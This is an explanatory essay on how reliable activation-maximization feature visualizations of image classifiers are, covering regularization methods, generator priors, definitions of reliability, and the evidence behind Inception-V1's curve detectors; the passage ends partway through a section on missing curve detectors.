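# How reliable are feature visualizations made by activation maximization?

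## What is feature visualization, and what would make it reliable?

Feature visualization is a technique for studying artificial neural networks, chiefly those that process images. It synthesizes an image that makes one small part of a network respond as strongly as possible, and a researcher infers from the image what that part responds to. If the image fills up with curved lines, the part presumably responds to curves. The technique dates from 2009, and much of what researchers believe about the inner workings of image-processing networks is based on it. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this reliance and question whether it is justified.

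### Units, channels and activations

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a label. Most research on feature visualization uses Inception-V1 (also known as GoogLeNet), a classifier that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). Its input is a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, for a total of 150,528 numbers. Its output is 1,000 numbers, one for each category in a contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The categories are fine enough to separate a Siberian husky from an Eskimo dog. The network has 22 layers with adjustable weights.

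A layer consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The number a neuron passes on for a given picture is its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the final output matches the labels of the training photographs, but nobody decides in advance what a neuron in the middle of the network should respond to.

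Most layers of Inception-V1 are convolutional. In these layers, one small set of weights slides across the whole picture and produces a result at every position. The grid of results from one such set is a channel, or feature map. The layer mixed4a has 512 channels of 14 by 14 positions each, which makes 100,352 neurons. The 196 neurons of a channel all respond to the same pattern, each in its own place, so researchers usually study the channel as a whole and average its activations over all positions. They use the terms loosely. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah et al., 2020) surveys the network's "first 1,056 neurons" but uses "neurons" to mean channels. A "unit" is anything that gives one number for one picture, whether a single neuron or a whole channel.

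Units in the first and last layers of a network are fairly easy to interpret. The weights of a first-layer unit apply directly to pixels, so they can be displayed as a small picture, and each last-layer unit has a known category. The weights of a unit in a middle layer apply to the activations of other units, and a table of such weights means little to a human reader. The usual account, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defend in *Zoom In*, is that the earlier middle layers contain detectors for edges and curves, while the later ones contain detectors for things like floppy ears and wheels. Feature visualization supplied much of the evidence for this account.

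### Two ways to maximize an activation

The underlying idea goes by the name of activation maximization. Write a(x) for the activation of the chosen unit when the network receives picture x, and keep all the weights fixed. The task, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) set it out in their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, is to find

x* = arg max a(x),

that is, the picture x* for which a(x) is highest.

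One way to look for x* is to run a large set of photographs through the network and keep those with the highest activations, which are called natural exemplars. The other way is to synthesize an image. The computer starts from random noise, calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats. "Feature visualization" usually refers to this second method, though in practice the method needs substantial additions to produce a legible image.

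Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) coined the term activation maximization in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* and gave reasons for going beyond photographs. A researcher who searches a dataset must decide how many photographs to keep and how to work out what they have in common. Often only part of each photograph drives the unit, and it is hard to tell which part by looking. Synthesizing a picture x avoids these problems, but x needs a limit. Erhan and colleagues fixed its magnitude, requiring ‖x‖ = ρ for some constant ρ. A first-layer unit shows why, because its total input is a weighted sum w·x plus a constant. Doubling the contrast of x doubles the weighted sum, so without a limit there is no maximum. With the limit, the best picture is ρw/‖w‖, which is the unit's own weights rescaled. Activation maximization therefore gives the same result here as displaying the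 weights, which is some reason to trust it deeper in the network, where no such check exists.

A dataset search can return only pictures that someone took, while synthesis searches every possible arrangement of pixel values, nearly all of which look nothing like a photograph. Proponents consider this wider range an advantage. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), which extends the technique to vision transformers, a newer type of image network, argues that units often respond to concepts that natural images do not fully represent. But the wider range also causes most of the problems, because people want to know how a network handles photographs.

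Both procedures work best if a unit responds to one kind of thing, but many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Unit 55 of layer mixed4e in Inception-V1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that the three share. A common explanation, summarized in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), is that networks learn to represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over several neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate these concepts. It re-expresses a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one picture, from which it can reconstruct the original activations. Ideally, each feature stands for a single concept. Each feature also has a numerical value for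 a given picture, so one can maximize it like any other unit. In practice, according to *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), most methods for explaining these features simply display the inputs that activate them most.

### What the method's developers claimed for it

The 2009 report cautiously suggested that a pattern to which a unit responds maximally "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". "First-order" has roughly its mathematical sense here, meaning a first approximation that will need corrections.

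Erhan and colleagues used small networks with three hidden layers and small pictures (handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and patches of natural images of 12 by 12). They ran the optimization from nine random starting points and found, to their surprise, that most runs ended in roughly the same pattern with nearly the same activation. If every run ends in the same pattern, one image is a reasonable summary of the unit. They also fed each unit's pattern back into the network, measured the other units in the layer, and found that the pattern was mostly specific to its own unit. But on patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the runs no longer ended in the same pattern. Erhan and colleagues thought it "perhaps unrealistic" to expect simple representations of higher-layer units as pictures grew, although they held out some hope for convolutional networks. A picture for Inception-V1 has about 125 times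 as many pixels as the 20 by 20 patches.

Eight years later, *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) made stronger claims. It presented legible, often striking images for every channel of Inception-V1, and argued that optimization "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". Suppose, for example, that the photographs that most activate a unit all show boats on open water. The unit may respond to hulls, water or a flat horizon, and we can't tell which from the photographs because the three always appear together. Optimization that starts from noise should add water only if water raises the activation. If the resulting image shows only hulls, then hulls look like the cause. *Zoom In* goes further, saying that feature visualization "establishes a causal link", because the procedure put everything in the image there to raise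 the activation.

That argument does show that the synthetic image causes a high activation. But it takes separate evidence to show that whatever a person recognizes in the image also drives the unit when the input is a photograph.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledged that optimization generally yields just one extreme example, whereas a dataset shows varied examples across the whole range of activations. They wrote that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and saw it as a component to combine with other tools. The *Overview of Early Vision* makes a more modest claim for the method. It uses the image of a unit like a variable name in a computer program, as a memorable label in place of an index number, and doesn't intend the image to capture all of the unit's behaviour. Such a label can be useful without being very accurate, but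 Geirhos and colleagues point to proposals to use feature visualization for auditing, as part of the routine testing of AI systems, which would require much greater accuracy.

### Early doubts

The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte warned in 2015 (quoted by Geirhos and colleagues) that units resembling the hand-picked ones in publications may be the exception. He added that the meaningful quantities might lie in combinations of units rather than in single units. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues collected further criticisms in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Unconstrained optimization produces noisy images, so the appealing ones depend on constraints that people designed. An image that maximizes a unit's activation also may not show a different pattern that activates the unit to, say, 70% of its maximum.

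Leavitt and Morcos (2020) made the broadest criticism in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They argued that the field relied on untested intuitions, and that pictures made this worse because a vivid picture makes people feel they understand, whether or not it is faithful. Their precedent was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that supposedly mattered for a network's decision. These maps had been popular for years before a 2018 study by Adebayo and others found that many of the methods gave nearly the same map after the researchers scrambled the network's weights. The maps looked sensible because they traced edges, which people find meaningful.

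Leavitt and Morcos listed three assumptions that viewers of single-unit images easily make: that the image is representative of the unit's behaviour, that the unit is responsible for some well-defined part of the network's task, and that the unit's behaviour is representative of the network's. Only the first concerns feature visualization itself, and even a perfect image of a unit would not show whether the unit matters to the network.

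An example from the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár shows how an optimal input can mislead. In it, a unit responds to random noise, like the static on an untuned television, and its activation rises with a picture's probability density under Gaussian noise. That density is highest at the average picture, which is uniform gray, so optimization may produce a plain gray square. But actual samples of noise almost never fall near the average. With d independent pixel values, they lie about √d standard deviations from it, which is nearly 400 for an input the size of Inception-V1's. The gray square is the correct answer to the optimization problem, but someone who saw only that square would never guess that the unit responds to static. The example shows that a successful search for the maximum need not yield a typical input, but because the unit is hypothetical, it doesn't show how often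 real units behave this way.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

Leavitt and Morcos wanted hypotheses that an experiment could refute. An experiment can't yet refute the claim that feature visualizations are reliable, because "reliable" can mean at least four things.

Reliability can mean that people who see a feature visualization can predict what activates the unit. This is close to the standard that *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) sets for explanations of units in words. Under that standard, a good explanation approximates the function from input to activation in terms a human can grasp, so that people can tell which inputs activate the unit strongly and which do not. Borowski and colleagues tested prediction by showing participants synthetic images for a unit and then asking which of two new photographs activated it more. Participants did clearly better than the 50% expected from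 guessing, but they did better still when shown natural exemplars instead of synthetic images.

On a stricter reading, an image is reliable only if the network processes it much as it processes photographs of the same thing. Two pictures can produce the same high activation in a late unit while activating quite different units in earlier layers. If this happens with a synthetic image for the category "cat" and photographs of cats, the synthetic image is evidence about how the network processes synthetic images rather than photographs. Geirhos and colleagues propose comparing the processing of the two as a sanity check. Failing it is a reason to distrust an image, though passing it would not prove the image trustworthy.

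Reliability can also mean resistance to tampering. Geirhos and colleagues call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data. Their formula for this definition describes the converse failure, in which two units have the same visualization but behave differently. In either case, a unit's visualization doesn't reliably reflect its behaviour.

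In the most demanding sense, a feature visualization is reliable if there is a mathematical proof that the image constrains what the unit does on other inputs. Such a proof would assume that the optimization found the true maximum and minimum of a(x), and would then establish something about a(x) for a new picture x: its exact value, its value to within some error, or at least whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum. There is reason for pessimism, because the location of a function's peak reveals little about its shape elsewhere unless we already know what kind of function it is. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) does derive some guarantees for another kind of explanation, which matches a unit to a named concept by comparing the two over many test inputs, whereas feature visualization uses only one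 or a few extreme inputs.

A visualization can meet one of these standards and fail another. People might predict a unit's responses well from an image that looks right to them, even if the network processes that image abnormally. Good scores on a prediction task may not generalize beyond the units and photographs tested. How much each standard matters also depends on who is using the visualizations. A researcher exploring a network she trained herself has little reason to worry about tampering, but a regulator examining a company's network has to consider that the company may want the images to mislead.

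## How are the images made, and how much comes from the method?

A feature visualization depends only partly on the network under study. The network determines the activation for any given image, but researchers choose which activation to maximize, how to search, what to penalize and when to stop. These choices can change the image a great deal.

### Climbing the gradient

The usual way to adjust the pixels, starting from an image x₀ of random noise, is gradient ascent. At each step, the computer works backwards through the network's layers to find the gradient ∂a/∂x, which gives, for every pixel value, the rate at which the activation would rise if that value increased. It then adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* writes the rule as

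xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ,

where ε is a step size that researchers choose by trial and error. Training a network involves nearly the same calculation, except that training adjusts the weights and leaves the images alone.

Gradient ascent is not guaranteed to find the x* of the definition. The gradient indicates only which small changes to the current image would increase the activation, so the search can stop at an image that no small change improves, even if a very different image would activate the unit more. A feature visualization is therefore the best image that one particular search found.

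The survey includes an image that this bare procedure produced for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an eight-layer ImageNet classifier. The network classifies the image as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained noise.

### Why the result is noise

This outcome is typical. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune ran gradient ascent on the class outputs of a similar network until its confidence in the chosen class reached 99.99%, and most of the images were unrecognizable. Their leading explanation is that a classifier learns only to divide possible images into regions, one for each class. The region for lions has to include the lion photographs in the training set, but it can extend far beyond them. An image deep inside the region gets a high score for "lion" even if it looks nothing like a lion.

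That explains why unrecognizable maxima exist, but not why they are so grainy. *Feature Visualization* attributes the grain partly to the network's architecture. Some layers apply their weights only at every second position, or keep only the largest of several neighbouring results (pooling). Some pixels then influence the next layer more than their neighbours do, which gives the gradient a checkerboard pattern, and the search adds that pattern to the image at every step. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say they don't fully understand the phenomenon. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* also points to a mismatch in frequencies. Natural images consist mainly of low frequencies (gradual changes across the picture), while the gradient often has large components at high frequencies (abrupt changes from one pixel to the next).

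The noise is closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that a network misclassifies them. If gradient ascent on the "ostrich" output starts from a photograph of a school bus instead of random noise, the result can still look like a school bus to a person while the network labels it an ostrich. Changes too small to see can have a large effect because they add up across many pixel values. If every value moves by a tiny amount δ in the direction that raises the activation, the activation rises by roughly δ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For Inception-V1, that sum has 150,528 terms.

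Under the definition x* = arg max a(x), noise is a better answer than a clear picture of a bell pepper if it activates the unit more. Getting a legible image therefore requires changing the optimization problem.

### Penalties on the pixels

The standard change is to subtract a penalty:

x* = arg max [a(x) − λR(x)].

The function R, the regularizer, is large for images that a researcher considers unnatural, and the constant λ sets how heavily it counts. Each step now follows the gradient of the whole expression:

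xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε (∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ − λ ∂R(xₜ)/∂xₜ).

The simplest regularizer penalizes large pixel values. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used R(x) = ‖x‖², the sum of the squared pixel values, measured from the average training image. According to the survey, this amounts to assuming that images follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around the average one. The assumption is crude, since static fits it as well as a photograph of the same contrast does. Even so, the penalty brought out some recognizable features, such as dog faces and cup handles. When Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune repeated the experiment, regularization made the images more recognizable and slightly lowered the network's confidence.

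Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, found that a hard limit on pixel values was not enough, because many pixels ended up at the limit. They therefore added a penalty on the sixth power of a pixel's intensity, which hardly affects ordinary pixels but rises steeply for extreme ones.

Total variation, a regularizer that acts directly on the grain, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is based on the assumption that images consist of patches of fairly even colour. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the standard version left isolated spikes in their reconstructions, and that a version with a heavier penalty on large differences removed the spikes but blurred the picture. Other researchers instead blur the image slightly at every step, which has much the same effect, and *Understanding Regularization to Visualize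 Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) derives a general framework for regularizers of this sort. *Feature Visualization* points out that all of these methods discourage edges as well as noise, because both involve abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

### An example with two pixels

A very small case shows how far a penalty can alter the picture. Suppose an image has only a left pixel x₁ and a right pixel x₂, and a unit computes

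a(x) = x₁ + 5x₂,

so that it responds five times as strongly to the right pixel as to the left. With the size penalty 0.5(x₁² + x₂²), the search maximizes x₁ + 5x₂ − 0.5(x₁² + x₂²). The slopes of this expression are 1 − x₁ for the left pixel and 5 − x₂ for the right, and both are zero at the image (1, 5). Those are exactly the unit's weights, as in the first-layer case of Erhan and colleagues, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes roughly the same result for convolutional filters.

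Now add the smoothing penalty (x₁ − x₂)². The slopes are zero when

1 − x₁ − 2(x₁ − x₂) = 0 and 5 − x₂ + 2(x₁ − x₂) = 0.

Adding the two equations gives x₁ + x₂ = 6, and subtracting one from the other gives x₂ − x₁ = 0.8, so the image is (2.6, 3.4). The unit hasn't changed, but the right pixel is now only 1.3 times as bright as the left, and the activation has fallen from 26 to 19.6. Someone who saw this image without knowing about the smoothing would conclude that the unit responds about equally to both pixels. A unit with weights 2.6 and 3.4 would produce the same image under the size penalty alone.

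The image therefore mixes what the unit responds to with what the regularizer favours, and it doesn't show how much comes from each. In this example, a viewer who knows both penalties can recover the weights 1 and 5 by putting 2.6 and 3.4 into the two equations. This isn't possible for a deep network, because the corresponding condition, ∂a/∂x = λ ∂R/∂x, gives the unit's gradient only at the finished image and doesn't determine how the unit responds to other images.

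### Random transformations and Fourier space

Random transformations discourage noise without an explicit penalty. Before each step, the computer shifts the image by a few pixels in a random direction (jitter), and it may also enlarge, shrink or rotate it slightly. The search then favours images that activate the unit on average over all these versions. Noise that depends on the exact alignment of pixels loses its effect when it moves, while a picture of an ear still shows an ear after moving one pixel. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that jitter gave crisper images, which they attributed to jitter offsetting the skipping of positions in the early layers. This method relies on the unit's response not changing much under small shifts and turns. That seems a safe assumption for an ear detector, but less so for a unit that responds to fine texture or to an exact position.

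Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined transformations with a search that adjusts the strengths of waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the Fourier transform converts between pixels and waves. The researchers scaled the waves so that each frequency carried equal energy. They also measured how colours vary together in the training photographs and corrected for that. As a result, each step changes broad shapes more and fine grain less. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), whose *DORA* method compares units by their most activating inputs, credit this representation with reducing the adversarial noise of earlier methods.

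In principle, the change affects the path of the search but not where the maxima are. For two pixels, the waves are the average and the difference. Taking larger steps in the average and smaller steps in the difference would keep the image smooth for longer, but with only the size penalty the search would still end at (1, 5). A deep network has many local maxima, so a different path can lead to a different one. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether their method only speeds up the search or also acts as a regularizer. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving the longer they ran it, which suggests that it was slowly approaching the same result. But with all other regularizers off, the images made with the Fourier method still seemed to contain less high-frequency noise.

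Their full procedure, which later studies often treat as standard, runs for 2,560 steps. Each step pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, enlarges or shrinks it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding. Newer methods add further constraints. For example, MACO (2023) holds the strength of each frequency at its level in natural images, and Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) match distributions in *VITAL* to avoid the repetitive patterns and artifacts they see in current methods.

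### Image generators as priors

The methods so far use simple rules about what images look like. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced the rules with a second neural network that had learned to draw. This generator, G, turns a code y of 4,096 numbers into an image. Its training had two main aims: to reconstruct ImageNet pictures from their activations in a late layer of CaffeNet, and to make the results hard for another network to distinguish from real pictures. The search then adjusts the code instead of the pixels:

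y* = arg max [a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖].

The gradient passes back through the network under study to the image, then through the generator to the code, so the search can reach only images that the generator can produce. These images looked almost real, with a single lamp or bird in natural colours, whereas earlier methods had scattered fragments of the object across the picture.

This realism could be misleading, because a generator that has learned to draw whole birds might add one to the image of a unit that responds only to feathers. To test for this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of them. They cut the altered pictures into quarters and shuffled the pieces for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the pictures for the third. They then visualized the output units with the same generator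 as before. Units for the ordinary classes gave coherent, naturally coloured images, while units for the altered classes gave cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out details, depending on the network.

They also asked why the images for some classes showed patches of fur or paint instead of a whole animal or vehicle. Few of the training pictures for those classes showed the complete object in a standard view. The share was 2% for school buses, compared with 31% for table lamps. When they moved the standard views of school buses into a separate class and retrained the network, the images for that class's unit showed entire buses with wheels and windows.

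These experiments are good evidence that the broad character of the images comes from the units, but not that every detail does, because the alterations were large, they affected every picture in a class, and the comparison was by eye. The quality of the generator's images also depended on the network under study. They were best for networks built like CaffeNet, worse for Inception-V1 and worse still for ResNet. ResNet is much deeper, though, and its images may be worse because greater depth makes the gradient less useful. In the 2019 survey, three of the researchers still considered it unclear whether a given visual feature comes from the generator, the network or both, and warned that a powerful prior may make misleading images more likely.

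Nguyen and colleagues report that they chose λ, the step size and the number of steps by trying random combinations and keeping those that gave the highest-quality images. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognizable it was, so a recognizable image is not evidence that the search came closer to the unit's maximum.

### What to maximize, and when to stop

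The image also depends on the choice of a(x). If a(x) is the activation of a single convolutional neuron, only the part of the image that feeds into that neuron matters. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert mostly maximized whole channels instead. A channel's average activation rises whenever its pattern appears in another place, so these images tend to fill with copies of the pattern. The repetition comes from the averaging and doesn't mean that any neuron responds to repetition.

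For an output class, the choice is between the score s_c that the network calculates for class c and the probability that it derives from all the scores,

p_c = exp(s_c) / Σₖ exp(sₖ).

Simonyan and colleagues maximized the class score rather than the probability, because the search can raise the probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes. Most later work does the same, and images that maximize the probability generally look worse, though *Feature Visualization* mentions that the probability may just be harder to optimize. But according to the survey, an image that maximizes the score for "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to activate the "impala" unit strongly too, so it doesn't show what sets the hartebeest apart. Nguyen and colleagues found that images made from the scores for Indian and African elephants were almost indistinguishable, while preliminary images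 made from the probabilities showed distinct patterns that were hard to interpret.

When to stop the optimization is also a matter of judgement. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran 300 steps, *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* uses 1,000, and the experiments with fooling images stopped at a fixed level of confidence. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a schedule of five phases with different settings. The first three last 150 steps each and go from heavy smoothing to light, so that a blurry object forms first and then sharpens. For one figure, Geirhos and colleagues used the stopping points that looked best, which were 512 steps for three of the images and 6, 32 and 6 for the others. They remarked that there is no principled way to choose, but the choice made little difference in their case, since longer runs gave similar images with excessively strong colours.

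When a regularizer takes effect gradually, the number of steps can change the image. For example, suppose the search for the two-pixel unit with both penalties starts from a blank image (0, 0) and uses a step size of 0.1. After one step, the right pixel is five times as bright as the left, as expected from the weights. It is about twice as bright after five steps, and 1.3 times as bright if the search runs to the end.

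### The case for regularizing anyway

A regularizer is still worth using, because the images are usually illegible without one. Mahendran and Vedaldi add that people apply these networks to natural images, so there is comparatively little interest in how they behave on anything else. On this view, the noise does maximize a bell-pepper unit, but few people want to know how the unit responds to noise.

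A regularizer can even make an image more informative. Real pixel values are bounded, for example between 0 and 1. With no penalty, the two-pixel unit then gives the image (1, 1), because raising either pixel always increases the activation. Every other unit with two positive weights gives the same image. Adding a size penalty of 2.5(x₁² + x₂²) changes the result to (0.2, 1), which restores the one-to-five ratio of the unit's weights. Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that regularization could allow reliable predictions of a linear unit's behaviour where maximization alone does not.

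It is hard to decide how much to regularize. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert place the methods on a spectrum, with unregularized noise at one end and photographs from a dataset at the other. Weak regularization leaves images that have little to do with the network's normal use. Strong regularization brings back the problem that synthesis was supposed to solve, which is telling what a unit responds to from what usually appears alongside it. For example, a generator trained only on pictures of boats on water may draw water under every boat, whether or not the unit responds to water.

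Comparing images made with different regularizers is a partial check, since a feature that appears under quite different assumptions is more likely to come from the unit. Nguyen and colleagues compared their generator's images with images made using total variation and a starting point averaged from real photographs, for hidden units in every layer of a CaffeNet. The two methods often showed the same feature for a unit. The clearest exceptions were units for human and animal faces, which the generator drew badly. But both methods push towards natural-looking images, so they could also show the same feature when it did not come from the unit.

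## What has feature visualization revealed, and how was it confirmed?

In 2015, Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka published *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, with images they had made by maximizing the outputs of an image classifier. The images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The researchers guessed that the training photographs rarely showed a dumbbell without someone lifting it, so the network had learned the arm as part of the object.

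Their regularizer only favoured images in which neighbouring pixels were similar. That can't produce arms, so the arms presumably reflect something in the network. But the images don't show how much the arms matter, and the network might recognize a dumbbell on a bare floor almost as well. Finding out would require comparing its responses to photographs with and without arms, or retraining it on different photographs, as Nguyen and colleagues did to explain their images of school buses.

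The dumbbell images suggested a hypothesis but could not confirm it, which has usually been true of feature visualizations. Researchers tested two later findings far more extensively: curve detectors in Inception-V1 and multimodal neurons in a network called CLIP. In both cases, the strongest evidence came from experiments that did not depend on synthetic images.

### Ten units that respond to curves

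Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) devoted a long article, *Curve Detectors*, to ten units in mixed3b, an early layer of Inception-V1. They hoped to make progress on a disagreement over whether a network's units track properties that people can put into words. Curves are only a small step beyond edges, which most researchers agree networks detect. A computer can also draw curves easily, and mixed3b is close enough to the input that researchers can trace the computation back to the pixels.

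According to Olah and colleagues, each unit responds to curves of one orientation, whatever their colour, brightness or texture. Its activation falls gradually as the curve turns away from that orientation. They put the radius of the curves at around 60 pixels.

Cammarata and colleagues separated the statement that a unit "detects curves" into several claims. The first is that curves themselves raise the unit's activation, rather than something that tends to accompany curves. They also claimed that the units respond to a wide variety of curves, that they have no other meaningful function, and that the ten units together cover all orientations. They used synthetic images mainly to support the first claim.

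The synthetic image for each unit shows curves in a single orientation. The two sides of the curve have contrasting colours, and short lines stick out from it at right angles, an effect the researchers call combing. A person looking for curves might have missed combing without the synthetic images, but the images do not explain it. It appears in many networks, including some trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. The researchers considered several explanations, such as wheel spokes and the marks around a clock face, but did not clearly favour any of them. Combing may just be a side effect of how the network builds its curve detectors.

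The researchers also ran the optimization with an added term that rewards variety among the images. Every image still showed curves, which is good evidence that nothing else activates the units about as strongly as curves do. Cammarata and colleagues acknowledge that a unit could respond to something else at lower activations, and this test does little to rule that out.

### Photographs at every level of activation

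To check for this, they studied how unit 379, one of the ten, responded to ImageNet photographs. Before the network replaces negative values with zero, the unit's total averages about −200 and is positive in only 11% of cases. They then picked photographs at random from each part of the range of totals.

The photographs with the highest totals contained curves like the one in the synthetic image. Those with slightly positive totals had curves that were too flat or somewhat off in orientation. Totals near zero mostly came from straight lines and pictures without curves, and the most negative totals came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the unit's orientation.

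Photographs can also mislead viewers about what a unit detects. Many of the photographs that activated unit 379 most were of clocks, but the unit seems to respond to the clocks' round edges. Its total is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer, mixed3a, so the researchers could calculate how much each earlier unit contributed for a given photograph. They then synthesized images to activate the main contributors together, and these images showed curves.

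One of the researchers also labelled more than 800 pictures by hand without seeing their activations. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, curves of an opposing orientation and unrelated pictures, and these groups separated cleanly by activation. Some pictures activated the unit even though he had noticed no curve in them. For many of these, the images of the contributing units showed faint curves, and the researchers concluded that unit 379 sometimes finds curves better than a person does. That conclusion is less secure than the labelling result because the main contributors are themselves line and curve detectors. An image synthesized from them would tend to contain curves even if the photograph did not.

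High activations are also rare, with the number of pictures falling exponentially as activation rises. The researchers therefore multiplied each activation level a by its probability density p(a). The product, a·p(a), is that level's contribution to the unit's average output, so an activation of 100 that occurs in one picture out of a thousand counts as much as an activation of 1 that occurs in one out of ten. Curves and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the average output. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy pictures that activate the unit by mistake. If they are wrong, nearly half of the unit's output comes from pictures that we would have no reason to expect from its synthetic image.

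### Drawn curves and angles

Photographs don't come with measurements of their curves, so the researchers used a standard method from neuroscience and varied one property at a time. They first rotated photographs that activated a curve detector. As a photograph turned, one unit's activation fell and the next unit's rose, as it should if the units detect the same shape in different orientations.

The researchers then drew curves from scratch. The best drawings raised the unit's activation as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet, and their orientation and curvature were similar to those in the synthetic image. Colour made little difference. The synthetic image had implied that a plain arc in a certain position would activate the unit strongly, and the drawings tested this. The arc might have failed if the unit had depended on some fine texture in the image.

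Straight edges in the right orientation also activated the units somewhat, so the units might have been responding to any shape with that orientation. To test this, the researchers drew angles made of two straight lines. A unit responded when either line ran along the direction of its preferred curve, and it responded most when the whole angle was closest to that curve. Activation rose further as they gradually rounded off the corner. They could not draw every shape, but angles are a sensible test because they are so similar to curves.

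The drawings also showed that barely perceptible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations, which the synthetic images had not shown. The label "curve detector" therefore describes a general tendency and does not reliably predict the response to a particular curve.

In the next layer, mixed4a, unit 406 is better described as a detector for tilted circles than for curves. The photographs that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. With drawings, it had looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, with puzzling extra responses at two other angles.

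### The weights and a hand-made replacement

The evidence so far concerns how the units respond, but the weights that produce those responses provide further evidence. A unit in mixed3a connects to a curve detector in mixed3b through a 5 by 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. Olah and colleagues examined the grid that links an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation, and found that the large positive weights lie along the curve itself. The earlier unit therefore adds to the later unit's activation when it detects a piece of curve in the right place.

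They saw nothing in the weights that suggested a second cause of strong activation, though they could not explain many of the smaller weights. The curve detectors feed into units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, as one would expect if they detect curves. The grids are slightly simplified, because each combines two successive sets of weights and ignores the step between them that sets negative values to zero.

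To read weights this way, researchers have to know what the earlier units respond to, and they often learn that from synthetic images. The argument is therefore not fully independent of feature visualization. This matters less for curve detectors than for units deeper in the network, because only a few layers separate curve detectors from the pixels.

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested their understanding by building curve detectors. One of them set around 50,000 weights by hand, without copying them from Inception-V1. In this design, edge detectors combine into line detectors, lines combine into early curve detectors, and lines and early curves combine into full curve detectors. The same arrangement recurs at every orientation, which made the job more manageable than the number of weights suggests.

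The researchers then showed drawn curves to both sets of units. The hand-made units' activations were close to those of the originals across a range of radii and orientations, but the hand-made units did not match the originals' tolerance of varied colours and textures.

This was the most demanding test, because weights based on a wrong account of the algorithm would probably have produced quite different activations. The result shows that the account is enough to explain how the units respond to simple drawings, though the trained units may also do something else when the input is a photograph.

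Cammarata and colleagues wrote that they "understood the basics of curves at our first glance at them". The investigation took months rather than the week they had expected. For these ten units, a quick look at synthetic images and photographs gave the right general answer, and the later work confirmed it and found its limits. But the researchers chose curves partly because they are simple and easy to test, so the result is weak evidence about first impressions of units deeper in the network.

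This research also revealed less obvious units, such as high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine, busy patterns on one side and smooth areas on the other. They initially confused Olah and colleagues, who had not anticipated such a feature. They seem to help the network find the edges of objects in front of a blurred background. A viewer could easily mistake them for general boundary detectors, but *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that they also respond to a change of frequency where there is no object boundary. The same article tests them with drawn patterns, as *Curve Detectors* does for curves.

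### The missing curve detectors

The ten units do not quite cover all orientations. When Cammarata and colleagues plotted the responses to drawn curves, they found two large gaps and some smaller ones. Part of their explanation was that the layer also contains double curve detectors, which respond to curves in two very different orientations.

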